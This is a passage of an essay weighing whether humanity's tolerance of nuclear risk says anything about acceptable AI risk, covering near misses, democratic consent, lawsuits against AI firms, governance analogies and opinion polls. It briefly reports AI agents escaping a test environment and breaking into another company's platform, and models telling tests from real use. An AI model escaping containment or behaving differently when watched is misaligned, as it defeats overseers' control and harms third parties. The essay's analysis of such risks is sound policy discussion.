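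More cases might settle the matter, but few exist. Bennett, in a chapter published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that studying near misses has made flying and anaesthesia much safer. Those fields have many incidents to learn from and few people trying to cause harm, whereas nuclear use is rare and would usually be deliberate. The nuclear incidents therefore can't show either that the world was repeatedly minutes from destruction or that the safeguards would have held in a worse year. (What 81 years without nuclear war imply for its probability is a separate calculation.) The warning depends only on the weaker claim that good management does not fully explain survival, which the B-59 incident alone makes plausible.

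### A danger that outlasted the scares

The record would look better if people had responded to each scare by removing its cause. After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD did separate its testing from its live systems, and it launched no fighters during the false alarms of the following June. But people left the larger nuclear system in place and in some ways made it more dangerous.

In the late 1970s, American planners adopted an option to launch while an attack was still on its way. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before responding. In the 1980s the Soviet Union, afraid that a first strike would kill its leaders, developed Perimeter. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, this system let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders to the missiles. As of 2019, according to Kimball,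 the American and Russian presidents could still retaliate before anyone had confirmed an explosion.

People who see nuclear history as a warning argue that the time to refuse a dangerous technology is before rivals depend on it. Each side keeps its nuclear weapons because the other has them, so disarming alone looks reckless even to people who wish nobody had the bomb. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then scrapped them all, and its government told the public only in 1993, after it had dismantled them.

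This part of the case is easy to overstate, because the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since 1986. Pelopidas's project also found that the desire for nuclear weapons is "not universal but rare", so the spread of the bomb was never inevitable. Governments can remove much of the danger, but they have not removed the part that could still wreck civilisation.

### Nuclear command and democracy

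Governments began building nuclear weapons without public consent. Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb project only after he became president in April 1945. In Britain, Clement Attlee and a handful of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Parliament heard about it more than a year later. Ellsberg found that President Eisenhower had secretly authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own if they lost contact with Washington, so the rule that only the president could give the order did not always hold.

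Governments also hid near misses. Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years. After the 1979 alarm, sources told *The New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to justify notifying top officials, even though the president's command plane had taken off. People who don't hear about near misses can't accept the risk in the strict sense.

The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that nuclear strategy had escaped democratic control. Citizens who delegate decisions in a democracy can normally set the terms, follow what happens and change their minds. Dahl thought they had instead left final control of nuclear strategy to a small group, and he doubted they could easily gain control they had never had. He compared this group to Plato's guardians, the wise few who rule because they know best, and objected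 that technical knowledge does not settle the moral questions. For example, a physicist can estimate how many people a strike would kill but has no special authority on how many deaths a country should risk for its independence.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons violate the US Constitution. In her account, a conventional war requires Congress to declare it and then large numbers of citizens to agree to fight it, since soldiers can refuse, desert or stall. A nuclear launch avoids both checks because it happens too fast for Congress to declare war first and needs too few people to depend on broad consent.

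Defenders of the present system reply that Congress can't debate while missiles are in the air, and that voters knowingly choose the person who will decide. That is a fair answer for a retaliatory strike, but a much weaker one for a first strike, when a president might have days or weeks to ask Congress. It also doesn't answer Dahl, who was concerned with decisions about weapons and strategy, which take years.

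### The same complaint about AI companies

Dahl's argument applies to AI with little change. The engineers at the leading companies know the most about their systems, but that gives them no authority to decide how much danger other people should live with. Hendrycks and colleagues add that when several groups could each release something dangerous, the least cautious one decides for everybody, even if ninety-nine laboratories hold back and only one does not. The companies are also less accountable than nuclear command in one respect, because their leaders, unlike American presidents, do not have to win an election.

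Four American non-profits took a version of this argument to court on 12 November 2026. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, the most capable ones. Their complaint includes the line "Nor is any industry granted the right to self-regulate," as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

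The groups' legal theory is more modest than their aim of freezing new models. Swenson (2026) explains in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they rely on a California law against unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems, and that the groups have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

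Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

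The complaint also includes a close call. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a separate suit against OpenAI, identifies the victim as the AI hosting platform Hugging Face and alleges that Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack. It calls the episode "entirely foreseeable", the result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. Sagan similarly blamed NORAD as an organisation rather than one freak event. The difference is that the public learned about the OpenAI incident within months.

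The suit only partly fits the consent argument. If the groups won, a judge would make the decision instead of five companies, and the public still would not have voted on it. The groups can answer that the judge would be applying a law passed by an elected legislature, while the companies rely only on their own judgement.

### Did voters already agree?

One objection to this view is that elected governments kept nuclear weapons through dozens of elections in which Americans, Britons and the French could have voted for disarmament. Perhaps the public repeatedly consented to the risk.

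The closest any public has come to accepting nuclear risk was in Britain, where voters had a real alternative and turned it down. In 1983 the Labour Party campaigned on giving up the country's nuclear weapons and lost heavily. It lost again in 1987 on a similar promise, and polls at the time found that most Britons did not want to disarm alone.

But the 1983 election was also about the economy, the recent victory in the Falklands and a split in the Labour Party. It came 36 years after Attlee's decision, and by then rejecting the bomb meant disarming while the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. British voters also lacked information. Through the 1970s, governments of both parties secretly spent about £1 billion upgrading the country's nuclear missiles, and Parliament learned of it only in 1980, after the 1979 general election. People abroad still had no vote. So elections show that some voters,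 at some moments, preferred keeping the weapons to the alternative on offer, but not that anyone agreed to create the danger.

A defender of the AI companies could make the same objection today, since elected officials could stop frontier development but have not. According to Swenson, President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, while the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 stress the need to regulate. State officials, many of them elected, have gone further. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values. Claims Journal reports that after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Voters today can still act before anyone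 builds a superintelligence, whereas British voters got their clearest chance to reject the bomb decades after their government built it.

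## The view that the two cases are too different to compare

Some people doubt that society's survival of nuclear risk offers any lesson about AI, whether as a precedent or a warning. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies carry catastrophic risks, have peaceful and violent uses, and emerged amid competition between great powers. But they conclude that the differences are more significant than the similarities.

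They list ten differences, some of which, such as AI's resemblance to human intelligence, have little to do with how much risk people should accept. Of the relevant differences that they and other critics raise, some would make a risk from AI easier to justify than a nuclear one, and others would make it harder.

### A technology in daily use

Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and learning by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, bluntly rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons in a talk at Stanford. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's chips and that he recommends them to his own family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*).

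Huang has an interest here, since he wants to sell those chips to China. According to *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel's transcript of their April 2026 interview, Patel suggested that computing power is like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses, because the same chips can run a model that breaks into other people's software. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said one might as well say it about electricity.

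Because people use AI every day, their behaviour is better evidence of what they want than it is with nuclear weapons. Anyone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, so a billion users show that people want today's products. But the worst risks come mainly from more powerful systems that companies have yet to build, and a person can be glad to have current chatbots without wanting those systems.

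AI's benefits and dangers are also hard to separate. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and that the United States has energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms. AI has no such dividing line. For example, the drug-design system also turned up nerve agents. Avoiding the danger may therefore mean giving up some of the benefit.

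The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, thinks this contrast is too neat. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and military use, and governments settled that line by negotiation. They might negotiate one for AI too, but it would have to divide the uses of a product that people already rely on.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has the bomb or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This affects consent as well as strategy. Attlee's government faced a single decision about whether to build a bomb. AI companies release one slightly better model after another, and there may never be a moment when anyone thinks to ask the public. (The same article concedes that superintelligence might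 create such a moment, but calls it an "ambiguous and unproven concept".)

### Private owners and easy copying

Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. If voters ever accepted nuclear weapons, they accepted them in the hands of their own government and for their own defence. It is hard to see how that permission could extend to a company seeking customers. But private ownership also gives the public more power to refuse, because a government can license a company, sue it or close it down. No outside authority could do any of those things to a nuclear state.

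Software also spreads more easily than warheads. Intelligence agencies can usually notice when a country ships reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border, but anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained numbers that make it work. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that developers can't recall these models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. According to Klyman and Piliero, many models only a generation behind the best were already free to download in 2024. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) thinks that AI resembles nuclear technology in its potential for irreversible, worldwide harm, but that treaties may be too slow for something that spreads so cheaply.

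AI models are easy to copy, which makes their risks harder to accept because people cannot undo a release. Governments can dismantle warheads, but they could not delete every copy of a dangerous model that thousands of people had saved to their own machines. Releasing such a model therefore calls for a stricter standard than people might apply to a risk they can reduce later. This argument is weaker for a closed model, which its owner can switch off as long as nobody has stolen it.

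Critics disagree about how far hardware makes up for this. Klyman and Piliero call it a "fortunate similarity" that advanced AI needs specialised chips much as a bomb needs uranium or plutonium. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. AI Frontiers is sceptical because smugglers have taken many advanced chips into China and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

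In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study, Vermeer (2024) gives different answers for different kinds of AI. He thinks a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Training the largest models fits that description for now, but running a smaller one on a laptop does not.

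### No Hiroshima for AI

One argument is that people know roughly what they are putting up with in the nuclear case, because they know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, whereas with AI they are being asked to judge something nobody has seen. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths.

The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because the part of nuclear risk that threatens civilisation is a projection too. The bombing of two cities did not show what would happen after thousands of much larger explosions. Röhrlich also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. They took more than a decade to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and several of the people involved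 believed that nobody could prevent the spread.

There is also some evidence about the risks of AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers research published before December 2025, found that systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working on their own. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could cause testers to miss a dangerous ability. Several months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. None of this demonstrates that AI would cause a catastrophe, but before August 1945 people had less warning of what an atomic bomb would do.

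Experts also disagree widely about the risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. People attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it started, though they had chosen to come.

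Nuclear specialists also argue about the odds of war, but they mostly agree on how one could start and what the warheads would do. AI experts disagree about whether the central danger exists. Some of this disagreement may come from unfamiliarity, since the 2025 survey found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. A benchmark from nuclear history is of little help while the disagreement lasts, because Yampolskiy and LeCun could agree on the same limit for acceptable risk and still disagree about whether AI was over it.

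### Catastrophe without an attack

A nuclear war starts only if someone decides to launch an attack, even after a false alarm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start such a war anytime soon, but that it is making people more likely to do so. Losing control of advanced AI requires no such decision, and it could happen even if everyone involved wanted a good outcome.

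People who tolerate nuclear weapons are partly trusting leaders to be afraid of using them. That trust may be reasonable if Tertrais is right that the people in charge have usually been prudent, but fear of retaliation does nothing to restrain an AI system that its makers have misunderstood. Human decisions still matter, but they come earlier, when a company chooses to train the system and give it access to the world. The people making those decisions may not feel that they are doing anything like launching a missile. This difference applies only to loss of control, because misuse of AI and wars between automated forces both involve people who mean to do harm or are prepared to risk it.

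In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that critics and enthusiasts have both been comparing AI to the wrong nuclear danger. They think AI's disruption of global systems looks more like the slow, uncertain cascades of nuclear winter than the sudden destruction of a nuclear exchange. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow a nuclear war, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail in countries that no warhead hit. Disinformation already spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and synthetic images and video weaken people's shared sense of what is real. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack worry that equating AI with a sudden attack will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

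The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) develops a similar idea in more detail in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms interact over the years and weaken institutions, markets and trust between people. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

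If harm from AI builds up this way, it becomes hard to say what accepting the risk would mean. A nuclear war is one event, and a society can at least ask how likely it is in a given year. With accumulating harms, people might tolerate each one because it is bearable, without ever judging the total. They would then be living with a catastrophic risk that nobody had asked them to accept.

Polarisation and fake video already exist, but Kasirzadeh's route from such harms to permanent collapse is a hypothesis. Slow harms also give people time to notice and respond. And a nuclear winter begins with a nuclear war, so the comparison still includes a sudden event. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack wrote of "artificial un-intelligence" in early 2024, but systems have improved so much since then that sudden catastrophe deserves more attention than their essay gives it. Kasirzadeh treats both gradual and sudden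 catastrophe as possible, which seems the safer position.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on nuclear safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) treat the safety engineering that developed around nuclear power as the useful precedent. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and focus mainly on military uses of AI.

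Khlaaf and Myers West draw mainly on the engineer Chauncey Starr, who held that experts should measure a risk and that society should then decide how much of it to bear. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts made that decision as well. Khlaaf and Myers West write that elected representatives, regulators and experts set American safety limits on this model, including numerical ones for nuclear power, and that engineers still judge dangerous systems against them. Nobody has set comparable limits for AI. They argue that AI companies have set their own instead, and have used talk of an arms race with China to make looser limits seem patriotic.

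They find this ironic because Starr helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and did his later work during an actual arms race, yet never treated the race as a reason to relax. They also quote a 2025 speech in which Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things like "reliable power plants". They reply that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable.

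Much of their paper is about vocabulary. In older industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify specific aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. AI companies have borrowed the term for claims such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or saying how low the probability must be. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They fear that an official may approve a system because the paperwork uses familiar words, and that weak military standards will spread to policing, energy and border control. Such systems could also leave American forces with weaknesses that rivals could exploit, so racing to build AI for security may make the United States less secure. Khlaaf and Myers West want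 legislatures, courts and civil society to set the limits.

The argument somewhat overstates the public's role in deciding what risk was acceptable. Starr's revealed-preference method did not involve asking the public anything, and appointed regulators set many of the actual figures. But the argument does expose a weakness in the yardstick view, because anyone who uses nuclear arsenals as a benchmark is relying on a risk for which society never set a limit. Governments published limits for reactors, but no nuclear state appears to have published an acceptable yearly chance of nuclear war.

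Khlaaf and Myers West are much less convincing on existential risk. They put "existential" in quotation marks and treat the danger as unverifiable speculation that companies use to justify haste. In their view, the truly existential risks are the deaths that unreliable military AI is already causing. They also state that the neural networks behind current AI cannot solve problems outside their training data.

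Later events have undermined that last claim. Patel recounts that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, announced in April 2026, had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system designed to be especially secure.

The reasoning also has a problem, because a danger that nobody can measure may be large or small, and safety engineers normally expect the developer to show that a system meets a limit. If no company can do that for loss of control, Khlaaf and Myers West's own standard gives a reason to hold the technology back, which is what many people worried about extinction want. Society can also pay attention to future catastrophe without neglecting the people AI is harming now. Kasirzadeh argues that today's harms could be the early stages of a later collapse.

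### Hatz's defence of the comparison

In her review of research on this comparison, Hatz accepts nearly all the differences critics list but argues that they matter less than critics suppose, because most researchers aren't looking for a nuclear policy to copy. She finds that these researchers use nuclear history for three purposes that don't require the technologies to be much alike.

One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts. For example, a group led by Stafford combined the theory of nuclear arms races with the economics of patent races. They found that investing in safety can sometimes increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner.

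Researchers also use nuclear history to learn what fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance and refused. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will likewise reject any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive. Many writers have considered an IAEA for AI and found that software is much harder to inspect than uranium, which is useful to know before building such an agency.

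The third purpose is to widen the range of options. Before the Second World War ended, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. Since serious people once proposed that, international control of the most powerful computing hardware can at least be considered today.

Hatz acknowledges that there is only one nuclear history, which nobody can rerun with different choices. Writers can also choose the nuclear comparison partly for convenience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that the analogy is imperfect and adopts it partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions make an argument easier to follow, but they could still be wrong.

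Her defence works for claims about governance but not for claims about acceptable risk. A concept borrowed from nuclear strategy can be checked against the facts about AI and dropped if it doesn't fit, and a failed treaty can suggest what to avoid even if the next treaty covers something quite different. A claim about acceptable risk takes a judgement that people supposedly made about one danger, with its own benefits and alternatives, and applies it to another. That requires the two cases to be closely similar, and nuclear technology and AI differ too much in their use, ownership and spread.

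The differences between the two cases weaken the warning view less than the yardstick view, because much of the warning view concerns how institutions behave. Even if a language model has little in common with a warhead, a company's directors can commit to training a dangerous system without telling anyone, just as Attlee's ministers could commit Britain to the bomb without telling Parliament.

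## Whether people accept these risks or only live with them

Nuclear history can show how much catastrophic risk people will accept only if people at some point judged the nuclear risk worth running. Starr looked for such judgements in behaviour. Pollsters have asked people directly about both nuclear war and AI, sometimes in the same survey. Most respondents seem to tolerate both risks without approving of either, but they attach different conditions to each.

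### Ratings of everyday risks

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's assumption in 1978 with 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants rated the risks and benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power, and judged whether each risk was acceptable. On the scale that Slovic and colleagues describe, a score above 1 meant that a risk called for serious action such as legislation, and a score below 1 meant that the risk could grow before society needed to act.

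The participants judged most of the risks too high. If society had already found the best balance by trial and error, most scores should have been close to 1. The participants also saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit. A relation appeared only when the researchers replaced the current risks with the levels participants considered acceptable. These people were willing to trade risk for benefit, as Starr believed, but they didn't think society had made the trade they wanted, so the risks they put up with did not reveal their preferences.

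Seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent the public, and nuclear weapons were not on the list. People can also easily call a risk too high when nobody asks what they would give up to reduce it. But later studies repeatedly found the same dissatisfaction, and people who are unhappy with the risks of most everyday technology seem unlikely to be content with the risk of nuclear war.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

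Later researchers asked people to rate hazards on as many as 18 characteristics, such as controllability, deadliness and how well understood they were. Many of these ratings rise and fall together. People who call a hazard voluntary, for example, also tend to call it controllable and well known. The researchers reduced the characteristics to two main scales using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales behind many related ratings.

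Hazards can be rated on two scales, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is low for hazards that people choose, control and can easily reduce. It is high for hazards that people face unwillingly, that could kill on a global scale and that might harm future generations. Unfamiliarity reflects how poorly people understand the risk. Downhill skiing scores low on both scales, and radioactive waste scores high on both.

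Dread mattered most. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more they want it reduced and strictly regulated. Slovic and colleagues analysed ratings by 95 laypeople and found that perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread and −0.05 with voluntariness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rise in step. Whether a risk was voluntary, Starr's central distinction, therefore had almost no bearing on how risky these people thought it was, though it may still affect what they are willing to accept.

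League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, but experts ranked it twentieth because they mostly judged risk by the number of deaths in an average year. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when researchers asked them to, but they also considered the chance of a disaster when judging risk. That seems the better approach for nuclear war, because nobody has died in one since 1945 and a ranking by average annual deaths would place it below everyday risks such as cycling.

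Fallout from nuclear weapons is near the extreme end of the dread scale and somewhat towards the unfamiliar side. This is awkward for the yardstick view. On that view, the present level of nuclear risk is a benchmark because people have approved it, yet this is the kind of hazard they most want reduced.

AI may belong in two places on the map that Slovic and colleagues drew in the early 1980s. Today's chatbots are fairly familiar. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American adults, 62% said they understood at least a fair amount about what AI is. Probably few people dread a program that helps them write emails. A future system that nobody could switch off would pose an involuntary, potentially global risk that even its makers understood poorly, which would put it near radioactive waste or beyond. Researchers have already divided nuclear power in this way, rating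 uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents separately.

If advanced AI belongs in that corner, small accidents should alarm people out of proportion to the damage. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to judge, for each of 30 hazards, how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would warn of worse to come. Dread and unfamiliarity together predicted the answers closely, with a correlation of 0.92. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 killed nobody, and pollsters found widespread alarm about AI that September. But several heads of AI companies had also called for a slowdown by then, so the escape may not have been the main cause of the alarm.

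### Tolerating nuclear weapons while others have them

YouGov surveyed 1,148 American adults about nuclear weapons between 30 October and 2 November 2025. Of these, 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 65% worried about living through one. Only 9% said nuclear weapons were making the world safer, while 69% said they were making it more dangerous.

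People who gave these answers do not seem to think they have a good bargain. Yet few wanted unconditional disarmament. When YouGov asked what countries with nuclear weapons should do, 56% said they should get rid of them only if all the others did too, 12% said they should disarm whatever others did, and 14% said they should keep them.

More than two-thirds therefore favoured a world without nuclear weapons, but most of those people attached a condition that governments have never come close to meeting. Until it is met, they will put up with the weapons. They have made a real judgement about a bad set of options, like the family in the flat beside the busy road, who prefer the flat to having no home but would move to a quieter one at the same rent.

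In the same survey, support for disarmament depended heavily on whether the question mentioned other countries. When YouGov asked only whether the United States should dismantle all of its nuclear weapons, 39% were in favour and 39% against. When the choice included what other countries did, only 12% supported disarming regardless. Many of the 39% in favour had perhaps assumed that other countries would disarm too.

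Americans also view their own country's nuclear weapons differently from nuclear weapons in general. A third said that American nuclear weapons made them feel safer, a quarter said less safe, and another third said neither. About half were concerned about their own country's weapons, compared with 84% for North Korea's, 80% for Russia's, and 30% for Britain's or France's.

Far fewer Americans support the way the United States governs its arsenal. Only 11% thought the president should always be able to use nuclear weapons without the approval of Congress, which is the current rule. Another 34% would allow it only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, and 42% would require approval every time. So even among Americans who want to keep the weapons for now, most haven't accepted the risk under the current rule.

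These answers come from Americans, whose country has more than 5,000 warheads. But Sukin and colleagues found a similar mix of views in all 24 countries they surveyed, including countries without nuclear weapons.

### Wanting AI, but slower

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Public First survey of 2,064 adults for *Politico*, in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

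Most people wanted development to slow down, but the share who wanted it to stop depended on the options each survey offered. When Public First offered two, 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped.

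In a survey of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. NORC drew the respondents at random from a panel it had recruited by probability sampling, which makes the survey more reliable than the many online polls that rely on volunteers.

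Many people who use AI worry about where it is heading. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users may have been mostly younger, and younger people worried more about extinction in general, so using AI may not have caused the concern. But the result makes it even harder to treat using chatbots as consent to superintelligence.

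Distrust may explain part of the unease. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Labow reports that 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Slovic and colleagues cite Otway and Thomas's 1982 argument that disputes about risk perception are really about whether institutions have the right to decide and whether they share hazards and benefits fairly. If that applies to AI, people might accept a given chance of disaster from a public body but refuse it from a company, so no single limit taken from nuclear history could apply to both.

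### Opinion that moves

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how much they worry that AI will wipe out humanity. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs). It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

Each survey had a margin of error of about three or four points, so the smaller changes may be noise. The larger changes are probably real, but they differ by political group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Party loyalty may be shaping the answers, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction. By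 September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Starr's method works only if preferences are stable. Worry about nuclear war may be stable enough, since 69% of Americans were concerned about experiencing one in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, and 65% were in late 2025. Worry about AI changes too quickly for any one year's polls to establish what people will accept.

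### Slowing down even if China doesn't

Most American voters appear to want restraint on AI even if rivals do not show the same restraint, whereas most Americans would give up nuclear weapons only if rivals did too. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

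Pew Research Center (2026) found that most Americans thought it at least somewhat important for their country to lead the world in AI. But in the survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

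The two cases differ in how much a country risks by acting alone. Disarming alone would leave it exposed to destruction, but a safety law might mean only that Chinese models are better for a while. If voters came to see AI as the weapon that would decide the next war, they might insist on the same condition for AI as for nuclear weapons. The Fox question also doesn't make people choose between safety and defeat, because a careful country may still stay ahead.

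Voters attach a different condition to AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, by wide margins, voters across parties and age groups want companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. The institute campaigns for regulation, and few people would say they oppose human control of AI, but the other polls point the same way. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed them down.

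Under the nuclear condition, a government should keep its nuclear weapons as long as its rivals keep theirs, whereas under the AI condition, a company should not build a system until it can show that the system will stay under control. Someone who agreed with both majorities could tolerate the existing arsenals and still oppose training a superintelligence next year.

### The Australian survey and its "4,000 times"

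Few pollsters ask how much catastrophic risk people would accept, but the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of them wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

About half of the Australian respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life. Bostrom's break-even risk for the 20 years alone was one in three, about thirty times higher. Those who refused may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren, whom Bostrom's calculation largely leaves out, or they may dislike gambling with everyone's lives. Aaronson, by contrast, thought he might accept a 2% risk for the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

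Eighty per cent of Australians surveyed would also support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support a 50-year delay. In Bostrom's models, by contrast, the best delay is usually months or a few years. Older respondents would not live to see the benefits after a 50-year delay, so their support suggests that they were considering more than their own prospects.

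Noetel's headline claim, that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at no less than 4,000 times that of flying, needs more care. It seems to compare expected deaths. Noetel says commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, which roughly matches the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day.

The forecasters' lowest estimate was a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Spread over 75 years, that gives 600,000 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill about 2.25 billion people, a little over a quarter of humanity:

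0.02 × 2.25 billion ÷ 75 = 600,000.

The multiple depends heavily on that death toll. By the same calculation, AI would be about 1,400 times as deadly as flying if a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people, and about 14,000 times as deadly if it killed everyone.

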